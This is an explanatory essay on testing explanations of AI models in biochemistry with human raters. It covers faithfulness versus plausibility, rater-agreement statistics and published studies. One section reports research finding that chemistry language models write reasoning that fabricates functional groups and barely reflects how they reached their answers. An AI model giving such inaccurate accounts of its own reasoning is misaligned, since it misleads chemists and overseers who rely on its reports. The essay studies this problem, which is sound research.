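# Human-subject studies as a test of explanations in expert sciences such as biochemistry

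## What is being judged when an explanation is evaluated

Human-subject studies of AI explanations are experiments in which recruited people rate a model's explanations or do a task with them. They are part of explainable AI, the field that develops methods for giving people reasons for a model's outputs. In biochemistry, AI models now predict what a protein does, which protein a drug acts on and what properties a molecule has. Many of these models also supply explanations, and the researchers who build them need to tell good explanations from bad ones. Asking people is an obvious method, but its soundness is disputed in a field where few people can judge the content, experts disagree and results are hard to reproduce.

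Part of the dispute arises because an explanation can be "good" in several senses, and a study that measures one of them may reveal nothing about the rest.

### One prediction, three explanations

Suppose a model predicts that a certain molecule inhibits an enzyme. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and an inhibitor slows the enzyme down, often by sitting in its active site, the pocket where the reaction happens. A chemist who is deciding whether to make the molecule would like to know what lies behind the prediction. The explanation could take any of these forms:

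- Highlighted atoms. Software colours each atom by its influence on the prediction, and the atoms of one amide group (a carbon bonded to an oxygen and a nitrogen) come out brightest. Researchers call this feature attribution.
- A path through a graph of biological facts. The graph links compounds, proteins and diseases. Here the path runs from the molecule to a drug it resembles, from that drug to an enzyme it binds, and from there to the target enzyme, which belongs to the same family.
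- A written rationale. A language model writes that the amide forms a hydrogen bond with an amino acid in the active site and so blocks the enzyme's normal partner.

These explanations differ in how much they claim. The colours describe the model's arithmetic, though a reader may take them as a claim about binding. Each link in the path is a statement about biology that somebody can look up. The written rationale describes a mechanism in nature and implies that this mechanism was the model's reason.

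### Four separate questions

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model used to reach its output. If the amide highlight is faithful, altering the amide should change the model's score. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, such as a medicinal chemist who has seen many amides in active sites. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, defines the terms this way and points out that an explanation can have either property without the other. It gives the example of a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations, which will produce convincing text that may not describe the model.

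Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with highlights that people made, or by asking people directly, according to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). With either method, an explanation can score well when the model is wrong. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as a property that varies with the user's knowledge and bias, and that user studies can assess, unlike faithfulness.

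An explanation is scientifically correct if its claims about nature are true. A crystal structure of the molecule inside the enzyme could show whether the amide makes the hydrogen bond, or a laboratory could make the molecule without the amide and measure whether inhibition falls. Neither experiment shows how the model works. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning that faithfulness should not be confused with supplying the right argument for the task, because a model can reach the right conclusion by some other route.

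An explanation is useful if it improves a person's decisions or work. In the example, it would be useful if chemists who saw it picked more molecules that later worked in the laboratory than chemists who saw only the prediction. An explanation that met every other criterion could still fail this one if the chemists already knew what was in it.

These questions are easy to confuse, as a study of an enzyme inhibitor shows. *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) tests a model on a series of molecules around verubecestat, which inhibits the enzyme BACE, and compares the model's atom scores with published findings on how changes to the molecule altered its activity. The scores matched the direction of the effect for several changes but were wrong about other features. The model's input described only the small molecule, not the enzyme. Even where the highlighted atoms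 match regions known to matter for binding, the model has therefore not reconstructed the contact between molecule and enzyme. A written rationale about a hydrogen bond to BACE might be true and might persuade every chemist who read it, but it could not be a literal account of how this model reached its output.

### A convincing rationale that the model barely uses

Written rationales are the form of explanation most likely to persuade. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. In chemistry, software can check a statement such as "this molecule contains an amide" directly against the molecule's structure.

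Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, ran that check on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one task, the model has to produce a molecule's structure from a description. Chem-R, a chemistry model, got the structure exactly right 41% of the time. In nearly a third of those correct answers (13% of all answers), the reasoning cited at least one functional group (a characteristic cluster of atoms, such as an amide) that appeared in neither the description nor the molecule.

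Those fabrications are errors of scientific correctness. A different experiment in the same paper tested faithfulness, using statements that were true. Li and colleagues took correct answers, replaced the functional groups named in the reasoning with wrong ones, and had the model answer again. If the model had been relying on those statements, its answers should have gone wrong. The swap made 5.1% of 669 Chem-R answers wrong, while the same kind of swap in the question made 41.3% wrong. Across three models and several tasks, changing the reasoning made 1–11% of answers wrong, and changing the question made 16–78% wrong.

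Li and colleagues found that corrupting groups the model had worked out for itself had just as little effect. The small effect therefore can't be explained simply by the model recovering the right group from the question, where it often appears too. So a rationale can name a group that really is in the molecule, in terms any chemist would accept, and still describe something the model hardly used.

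This holds for the prose but not for everything the model writes. Chem-R also drafts fragments of structures in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Replacing a draft with a wrong structure spoiled 11.4% of answers, twice the figure for wrong group names in the same set. The drafts therefore influenced the answer more than the group names did, although they look less like an explanation. Li and colleagues did not show the rationales to chemists, so they did not measure whether readers take a fabricated group as evidence, though that danger is plausible. Their swaps are also an indirect measure, because nobody can observe faithfulness directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains. The available proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

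### Accurate highlights on a model with the wrong rule

The opposite failure is an explanation that accurately describes a model that has the chemistry wrong. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) chose the rule for binding themselves, so the correct rule was known. The target was ADRB2, a receptor rather than an enzyme, but the prediction has the same form as in the running example. They labelled a molecule as a binder if it had a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a positively charged nitrogen, which gave 934 binders and 14,290 non-binders. They trained a neural network on about nine tenths of the molecules, and it scored 1.0, the maximum, on the rest.

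They then highlighted the atoms with integrated gradients. This method starts from a blank input, moves towards the real molecule in small steps and adds up how much each atom contributes to the change in the output. The only thing it highlighted consistently was the charged nitrogen. To put a number on this, McCloskey and colleagues scored how well the atoms in the planted rule outranked the other atoms. A perfect ranking scores 1.0 and a random one about 0.5. The highlights scored 0.11. (For a single molecule, that is roughly what comes out if the nitrogen ranks first and the rule's eight other atoms rank below everything else.)

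Either the highlights misdescribed the network or the network had learned the wrong rule. McCloskey and colleagues tested this by editing molecules, and found that the highlights had described the network correctly. Guided by the highlights, they altered a binder slightly so that it broke the rule, and the network still gave it a binding score of 0.995. In an earlier test with a different planted rule, they edited atoms that the method had highlighted even though they seemed irrelevant to the rule. The molecule still obeyed the rule, but its score fell from 0.97 to 0.20.

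If chemists rated these highlights, those who knew the rule would give them low marks for leaving out the ring. The marks would be fair as a judgement of the science, but they would count against a method that had exposed a fault in a model with a perfect test score. The chemists would have given higher marks to a method that highlighted every part of the rule, even though it would have concealed the fault.

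The planted rule makes the case clean but artificial, since real binding data are noisier and nobody knows the full rule. Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, planted rules for a different type of model, which represents a molecule as a list of its fragments, and again found that high-performing models may not learn the correct rule. They also found that much of the credit given to irrelevant fragments arose because certain fragments tend to occur together in molecular data. A highlight in the wrong place therefore needs investigation before anyone blames the model or the explanation.

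### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the ways of evaluating explanations into three kinds. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) describes this scheme as widely used.

In an application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim meant this for researchers with a concrete use in mind, because it tests the system on that use. For the enzyme model, medicinal chemists would choose which molecules to make, with and without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task.

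A human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that keep the essence of the real one and that lay participants can do. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it because experts are difficult and expensive to recruit, and they thought it most appropriate for general questions, such as what sort of explanation people understand best under time pressure. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Someone with no chemistry could look at the coloured atoms and guess which ones to remove so that the model stops predicting inhibition. A correct guess shows that the person has understood something about the model, but it is not evidence about the enzyme.

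Functionally grounded evaluation, or the computed test, involves no participants and scores explanations by a formal measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim saw it as most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question, and possibly also when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. One of their examples is sparsity. If earlier studies have shown that people follow models with few features more easily, a researcher can count features instead of running a new study.

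On this original view, computed tests derive their authority from human-subject studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that "human evaluation is essential to assessing interpretability", which is hard to dispute given that they define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. Faithfulness and scientific correctness are defined without reference to a human, so the 2017 argument does not settle how to test them. Much of the later disagreement is about whether computed tests of those two properties need validation by people.

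Speith and Langer classify evaluations by whether they measure the quality of the information, the user's understanding, or how well the explanation achieves the user's goals. They warn against inferring one of these from another. People who report that they understand a system sometimes answer questions about it wrongly, and trust in a system can rise merely because an explanation makes an output look justified. Speith and Langer found no computed test for the third category, which covers usefulness, but they drew their examples from a single earlier review and call for a fuller search.

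### Measuring whether raters agree

Researchers who collect ratings also have to check whether another rater would give the same ones. Such agreement shows that the ratings are reliable but does not establish that they are right. Two chemists could agree completely about a Chem-R rationale and both mistake it for the model's actual reason for its answer.

For ratings in categories, such as "accept" and "reject", the usual measure is kappa, the agreement between raters beyond what chance would produce. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula as

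$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give. For larger panels, a version called Fleiss' kappa works from the share of rater pairs that agree on each item.

Take two raters who each judge 100 explanations of enzyme inhibitors. Each accepts 80, and they give the same verdict on 74:

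| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Rater A rejects | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agreed on 74% of the explanations. If each had accepted 80% at random, they would both have accepted 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them and both rejected 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19. This is "slight" agreement on a common set of labels, which *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* applies to surgeons' readings of scans while calling the categories arbitrary.

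Kappa depends heavily on how evenly the verdicts are split between yes and no. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) shows that 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when the raters say yes and no about equally often, but 0.32 when they nearly always say yes. In its most extreme table, both raters accept 90 of 100 items and disagree on the other 10, and kappa is −0.05. Shankar and Bangdiwala regard this as a defect and recommend another statistic. The low value has some justification, though, because raters who accept almost everything have given little evidence that they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Readers need the table of counts to know whether a low kappa reflects frequent disagreement or lopsided verdicts.

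For numerical ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the items rated and not from the raters. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, express it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. At an ICC of 0.5, real differences between explanations and unwanted variation are equally large. When the ICC is near zero, knowing which explanation was rated is almost no help in predicting its score. This can happen because the raters disagree or because the explanations are all about equally good. If one rater marks everything one point lower than a colleague, the version of the ICC that measures absolute agreement falls, while the version that measures consistency stays the same.

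Published ICCs are sometimes negative, even though a share of variation cannot be, because researchers estimate the share from a sample. The calculation takes the spread of the explanations' average scores and subtracts the spread that disagreement between raters would be expected to produce even if all the explanations were equally good. If the averages are closer together than that, the estimate is negative. For example, if two raters give three explanations the scores 5 and 1, 3 and 3, and 1 and 5, every average is 3 and the estimated ICC is −1. Liljequist and colleagues call a negative value a bad estimate, which can arise by chance, especially with few items.

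Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, report two real examples. They had two language models, instead of a person, grade four other sets of model answers to 40 clinical cases, including sets written by the grading models themselves. The ICC was −0.123 for GPT-4o's answers and −0.149 for Llama 3.3 70B's, and both confidence intervals include zero. Dinc and Ardic attribute the negative values to scores crowded near the maximum, which left little variation between cases. That explanation fits GPT-4o, which got 95% of the available points from one grader and 85% from the other, but not Llama, which got 56% and 63%. Llama's scores left plenty of room to separate strong answers from weak ones, but the graders did not agree on which were which.

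## The case against asking people

The case against human-subject studies has six premises. Lay participants cannot judge the content of a scientific explanation. Qualified experts are few and expensive, and they disagree with one another. A study's conclusion depends on what it measures, and its results are hard to reproduce. Finally, people's approval of an explanation does not show that it is true or faithful.

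Someone who accepts all six could conclude that such studies provide no evidence of how good an explanation is, or only that they are a poor first test or a poor test to rely on alone. Published critics tend to draw the weaker conclusion, though some of their premises seem to imply the stronger one.

### Lay participants and scarce specialists

Suppose a model recognises a photograph as a bullmastiff, a breed of dog, and participants score the regions that an explanation highlights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that people who know little zoology may give a higher score to highlights that mark the animal as a dog than to highlights on the features that distinguish a bullmastiff, even though the first kind would fit a poodle equally well. They offer this as an illustration and report no experiment on it.

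Biochemistry has close parallels, such as drugs that block kinases, a family of hundreds of enzymes that transfer phosphate groups from a molecule called ATP. Many of these drugs sit in the kinase's ATP pocket, where a flat ring in the drug forms hydrogen bonds with a stretch of protein called the hinge. The hinge is similar across the family, so the ring does little to explain why a drug blocks one kinase and spares the others. That usually depends on side groups that reach into corners of the pocket where kinases differ.

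Suppose a model predicts that a molecule inhibits one particular kinase. One explanation highlights the molecule's ring and another highlights a side group. A lay participant has no basis for choosing between them. A chemist with general training may well prefer the ring because it is familiar, and only someone who knows this kinase would ask about the side group. Most people could learn to spot a bullmastiff in a few minutes, but even a chemistry degree may not teach a rater enough to choose between these explanations.

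If a model has learned the wrong rule, as McCloskey and colleagues' network had, a specialist may also wrongly mark down an explanation that faithfully highlights the ring the model used.

Specialists of this kind are also hard to get. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) say that having experts annotate every explanation is costly and hard to scale, and cite a study in which seven physicians annotated only 18. Wang and colleagues say the same of human evaluation in general, but they cite a wage of about two dollars an hour on an online platform, which suggests that the expertise is the expensive part. Scarcity is a good reason to use experts' time carefully, but it has no bearing on whether their answers are worth having.

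### Disagreement, criteria and repetition

Havaldar and colleagues let users swap criteria in and out because experts in one field may disagree about which criteria matter most. The experts they worked with did reach consensus, so the risk of disagreement varies with the question.

Where experts do disagree, scarcity makes it worse. Averaging over several raters cancels some of their individual error. If $\rho$ is the reliability of one rater, measured as an ICC, a standard result called the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $n$ raters:

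$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If a single expert's ratings have an ICC of 0.2, a laboratory must average the ratings of 16 experts to reach 0.8. It can easily find 16 lay participants online but may be unable to recruit 16 specialists in one kinase. This calculation also assumes that raters err independently. If they all favour familiar mechanisms, adding raters will make the average more stable but won't reduce that shared bias.

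The choice of measure matters as well. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and task performance, and attributed this mainly to differences in method. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, add that contradictory results occur within single studies.

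But the results of computed tests also depend on the criterion chosen. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three computed criteria and shows that no two are guaranteed to rank explanations in the same order. This dependence is therefore a reason to state the criterion, and it gives computed tests no advantage over human-subject studies.

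Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations. Their paper, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, quotes the verdict that user-study results are "rarely replicable or even comparable". Wang and colleagues blame the variability from recruiting different participants each time. Sokol and Vogt argue that a researcher can apply a better computed measure to old results, but has to run the study again to use a better questionnaire. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, agree that most user studies lack reproducibility, and conclude that the field needs better ones. The evidence fits that conclusion equally well, so poor reproducibility cannot by itself show that researchers should stop asking people.

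These five premises describe studies as researchers usually run them, and each would be much weaker for a carefully designed study with enough money and the right specialists. But the premise about approval would hold even for a perfectly run study.

### Why approval cannot establish faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, argues that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. The main reason is that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct answers. The paper also rejects scoring explanations against answers that people have written, because people write down what the model should have done, and an explanation has to account for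 the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

Better raters would not help. Suppose two models both predict that a molecule inhibits an enzyme, but one relies on the amide group and the other on a charged nitrogen elsewhere in the molecule. A panel of excellent chemists sees the same picture for both models, with the amide highlighted. The picture is faithful only to the first model, but the chemists have no reason to rate it differently for the second, because it looks the same. A larger panel, or one in perfect agreement, would have the same problem.

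Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's output. Nauta and colleagues describe work by Adebayo and colleagues in which some of these maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the model at all. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may easily take it for the reason the model labeled the image "bird".

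Expert approval is a guide to faithfulness only if the model is known to use the correct chemistry, in which case a faithful explanation should look right to a chemist who knows that chemistry. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes the corresponding point that checking explanations against outside annotations works only on the assumption that the model already tracks the phenomenon. But the explanation is often needed to find out whether the model uses the right chemistry.

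#### Better decisions do not establish it either

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject measuring whether explanations help people do better work, as a test of faithfulness. They give a hypothetical example in which a system explains a language model by highlighting words. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights don't show how the model works.

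The same trick would work with molecules. The enzyme model might label each of 100 molecules "inhibits" or "does not inhibit" and get 70 right. The software would highlight a randomly chosen functional group when the model is right and a scatter of unconnected atoms when it is wrong. A chemist who accepted the predictions with a highlighted group and reversed the others would get all 100 right, even though the explanations describe nothing the model did.

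Explanations will help users somewhat if there is any correlation between how plausible they look and how often the model is right. A method could produce this correlation if its highlights happen to be tidier when the model is more confident, even though no real software could identify the wrong predictions in advance.

#### What happens when a field optimises for approval

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) extends the problem from single studies to the whole field. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. People tend to trust models that match their expectations. When those expectations are wrong, users can rate an explanation highly because it agrees with their error. Journals publish the methods that score best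 and other researchers imitate them, so a bias that is small in one study could build up over time. Herman gives no data on whether this has happened, but the mechanism is plausible, and the bias would be especially harmful in a science where the interesting explanations contradict expectations.

Herman proposes two separate steps and keeps human studies for the second. Researchers first build the most faithful explanation they can, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and score it by calculation. They then adapt it for readers, perhaps by cutting it to 10 levels, and study how people respond to that version.

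#### Where the argument stops

Jacovi and Goldberg's main reason is slightly overstated, because knowing one fact about a model can be enough to reject an explanation. The verubecestat model's input, for example, left out the enzyme. But a chemist who rejected a rationale for that reason would be relying on a fact about the model, not on a sense of what a good explanation looks like.

More importantly, the argument does not cover every kind of human-subject study. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will do, and the researcher compares their predictions with the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list this as a way to assess faithfulness. It would distinguish the two enzyme models, because participants who saw the amide highlighted would expect the score to fall when the amide was removed, and they would be right about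 only one of them. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) goes further and argues that some tests with people are more likely than computed tests to capture evidence of faithfulness.

The best evidence on this comes from a forward-simulation study of 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Participants saw line graphs with a highlighted region and predicted how a simulated AI would classify each graph. Baer and colleagues had built the AI, so they knew which region it used, and they made the highlight overlap that region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

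People's predictions were less accurate when the highlights were 70% or 55% faithful than when they were 100% faithful. Accuracy was no lower at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Forward simulation can therefore detect a badly unfaithful explanation, but it may not distinguish a good one from a slightly better one.

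Participants also rated the explanations, and their ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the result holds up, people's own sense of how well they understand an AI is least informative when the explanation is flawed.

### Treating an explanation as a scientific claim

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model works. Whether it is also right about nature is a separate question, and expert opinion ought to carry more weight there because chemists know something about enzymes. The objection to relying on expert opinion for that question comes from philosophy of science.

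Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that when scientists use AI to explain something in the world, the explanation should meet the same standard as any other scientific explanation. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, they hold that it must make testable predictions possible. Otherwise it risks becoming a "just so story", which someone can always invent with enough effort and nobody can refute. The phrase comes from evolutionary biology, where Gould and Lewontin criticised colleagues who looked for a useful purpose behind every trait.

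A useful test is one on which rival explanations disagree. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a molecule inhibits an enzyme because its amide forms a hydrogen bond in the active site. Let $H'$ be the rival hypothesis that an oily ring does the work and the amide is incidental. Both fit the existing data. By Bayes' rule, new evidence $E$ changes the odds between them as follows:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H' \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid H')} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(H')}$$

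A laboratory could replace the amide with a group of similar shape that cannot form the hydrogen bond. If a fall in inhibition has a probability of 0.9 under $H$ and 0.1 under $H'$, observing that fall multiplies the odds in favour of $H$ by nine. If a panel of chemists would find the hydrogen-bond explanation equally convincing whichever hypothesis were true, the likelihood ratio for their approval is 1, and it leaves the odds unchanged.

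Real experts are probably more likely to approve a correct explanation than an incorrect one, because they know which mechanisms are common and which are chemically absurd. Their approval can therefore inform someone who lacks that knowledge. But it reflects what the field already believes, so it is least informative when an explanation proposes something new.

Boge and Mosig's best example comes from drug research. Feldmann and colleagues trained models to distinguish compounds that act on two protein targets from compounds that act on one. They scored each structural feature by how much the prediction changed when the feature was absent. In several two-target compounds, the highest-scoring atoms formed the structure of caffeine, which suggested that this structure was responsible for their action on both targets. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found earlier laboratory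 work on a different set of molecules, in which caffeine derivatives acted on both proteins.

Boge and Mosig conclude that a real connection between caffeine and the double action is the only reasonable explanation left. That seems a little strong for a literature search, which can turn up supporting cases more easily than failures. They also describe more demanding tests, such as altering the caffeine part to see whether the double action disappears, or comparing varied compounds that contain caffeine with a control group that do not. Still, the search could have found nothing or contradicted the hypothesis, which makes it a much stronger test than polling chemists.

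This argument also limits what computed tests can do. Oh and Jin show that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation would not reveal how nature works. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither involves the mechanism in nature, and a model can predict well without using that mechanism. Oh and Jin conclude that the explanation can supply a hypothesis, but that support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as established theory or an experiment. Experts can help because they know the theory and can say which hypotheses deserve an experiment.

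### How much follows

The premises about cost, disagreement, criteria and reproducibility show at most that a study is expensive or noisy, so the strong claim does not follow from them. The premise about lay participants comes closer to supporting it, but only for questions that need scientific knowledge. The premise about approval supports a narrower but still strong claim that ratings alone cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, however well researchers collect them.

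The weaker claim, that human-subject studies should be neither the first test nor the only one, has much better support. They are slow and expensive, and Nauta and colleagues cite the point that small changes in a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than people could rate. It makes sense to discard the unfaithful ones by calculation before using experts' time. Other tests are also needed because people's approval doesn't show that an explanation is faithful or true. Sokol and Vogt offer perhaps the most defensible version of this view. They would use mainly computed tests for the method that generates an explanation, and they consider user studies invaluable for judging how well the explanation is presented to people in a particular setting.

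The main reply is that explanations exist for people. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls explainability "necessarily human-grounded" and concludes that researchers should use computed tests only to supplement studies with people. Pičulin and colleagues argue that user studies are key because the end goal of explainable AI is to meet society's needs. This argument is decisive for usefulness, because finding out whether an explanation improves someone's decisions or work requires observing people at some point. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and object only to treating usefulness as evidence of faithfulness.

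The reply does not apply to the other qualities. A medicine exists to help patients, and only a trial with patients can show that it does, but its manufacturer still measures its purity with a chemical assay. Similarly, even if an explanation is meant to help chemists, testing it on them may not be the right way to measure its faithfulness.

Studies of usefulness can also reveal harms that calculations on the explanations alone would miss. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when they were wrong. Asking participants whether they liked the explanations would not have revealed this. Bansal and colleagues needed to know which decisions were wrong, and finding that out for a newly designed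 enzyme inhibitor requires making and testing the molecule.

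## The case for better human studies

Defenders of human-subject studies accept many of the complaints about them. Pičulin and colleagues reviewed 607 papers that contain such studies and concluded that the current state of these studies holds the field back, but they still want researchers to rely less on computed tests. They argue that explanations exist to serve people, so a field that replaces bad studies with computed tests will keep improving its scores without learning whether its methods have any value. They propose higher standards for studies and more credit within the AI community for the people who run good ones.

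One of the faults they describe is fairly easy to fix. Most studies do not compare the explanation with a placebo, which looks like an explanation but carries no information. An example is "The molecule inhibits the enzyme because it has the features of an inhibitor." *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation will satisfy users more than no explanation, unless it is obviously false, so a comparison with no explanation is too easy to pass. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) used a stricter design. People had to choose the best age to claim Social Security, the American state pension, and received either no explanation, a placebo or an explanation they could act on. The researchers measured both how well people did and how satisfied they were.

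This design partly answers the objection about approval. If chemists given the real explanation choose better molecules than chemists given a placebo, the improvement can't come just from the comfort of having been told something. That result would show that the explanation is useful, but not that it is faithful.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

The best-known figure in this debate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of papers and preprints, and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts contained "XAI" or had a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". A second search kept only the 253 in which "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "test",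 "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of these, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested a method on people. Those 128 are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

The figure compares papers that people checked with a much larger set that they only searched by keyword, and it is almost certainly too low. The second search does not include the word "study", so it would miss an abstract that announces "a user study", as Baer and colleagues' does, unless the abstract also contained one of the listed phrases. Pičulin and colleagues found 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many, but even if all of them belonged among the 18,254, the share would be only 3.3%. Suh and colleagues defend their figure similarly, pointing out that a tenfold error would raise it to just 7%.

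Narrower samples give higher shares of papers with user studies. In the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues found user studies in 11% of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. They had a language model answer fixed questions about each paper, and its answers matched a human reader's in 22 of 25 checks. Nauta and colleagues, cited by Suh and colleagues, reviewed 300 papers and put the share at one in five. The share depends on which papers are counted, but in every count most researchers who publish an explanation method have not tested it on people.

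The 128 papers that did involve people were often weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many did not report the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers, which matters because colleagues have reasons to judge the work favorably. Many used college students in place of doctors, pilots or security specialists, and several that recruited domain experts had only two or three. Some asked only whether people thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with a plainly worse alternative.

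Suh and colleagues answer the usual objections to human-subject studies by comparing them with the datasets researchers use to measure a model's accuracy. Those datasets also contain human bias, take a long time to collect and may not match the intended use, yet everyone uses them. The comparison is fair for bias and collection time, but it is less helpful when participants cannot judge the content at all, because nobody would knowingly measure accuracy against labels from people who were guessing.

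Suh and colleagues concede that broader testing with people is likely unnecessary when researchers use explanations for scientific discovery and state the principles they have found, because the relevant experts can check those principles directly. They expect such cases to be a small minority of the field, but these cases are common in biochemistry, where a specialist can check many claims about binding against a crystal structure. The concession covers only scientific correctness. If a company gives chemists coloured atoms to help them choose molecules, it is claiming that the colours are useful, and Suh and colleagues would still want that claim tested with chemists.

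### Scores that do not predict benefit

Two experiments from 2022 suggested that computed tests do not predict which explanations help people. If they did, there would be less need for human-subject studies.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel et al., 2022) tested six feature-attribution methods on 1,150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. Participants saw five images with a model's answers, and most also saw highlights on the parts of each image that had supposedly influenced the model. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without highlights, and went through this cycle three times. Because the test images had no highlights, participants had to rely on what they had learned about the model's rule. Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had trained without explanations,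 so a score above 1 means the method helped.

The benefit depended heavily on the task. In the first task, a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the background. The best method, Grad-CAM, scored 1.34, and people who had trained with it predicted 84% of the model's answers in the last round, against 63% without explanations. In the second, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape, and the best methods scored 1.13. In the third, which involved two species of fox that the model often confused, none of the six methods helped.

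Colin and colleagues then compared these scores with a computed test of faithfulness called deletion, which removes the highlighted pixels in order of importance and records how far the model's score falls. Deletion did not predict usefulness. In the two tasks where explanations helped, some of the methods that helped least were among the best by deletion. With only six methods per task, this is weak evidence that faithfulness does any harm, but it is a good reason not to assume that a method chosen for its deletion score will help users.

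They attribute the failure on foxes to the fact that highlights show which regions of an image a model uses, but not which features of those regions. A person may learn that the ears matter without learning which ear shape indicates which species. The more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less useful the highlights were. Atom colours have the same limitation. A chemist can't tell from a brightly coloured amide whether the model is responding to its hydrogen bonding, size or polarity, and would redesign the molecule differently in each case.

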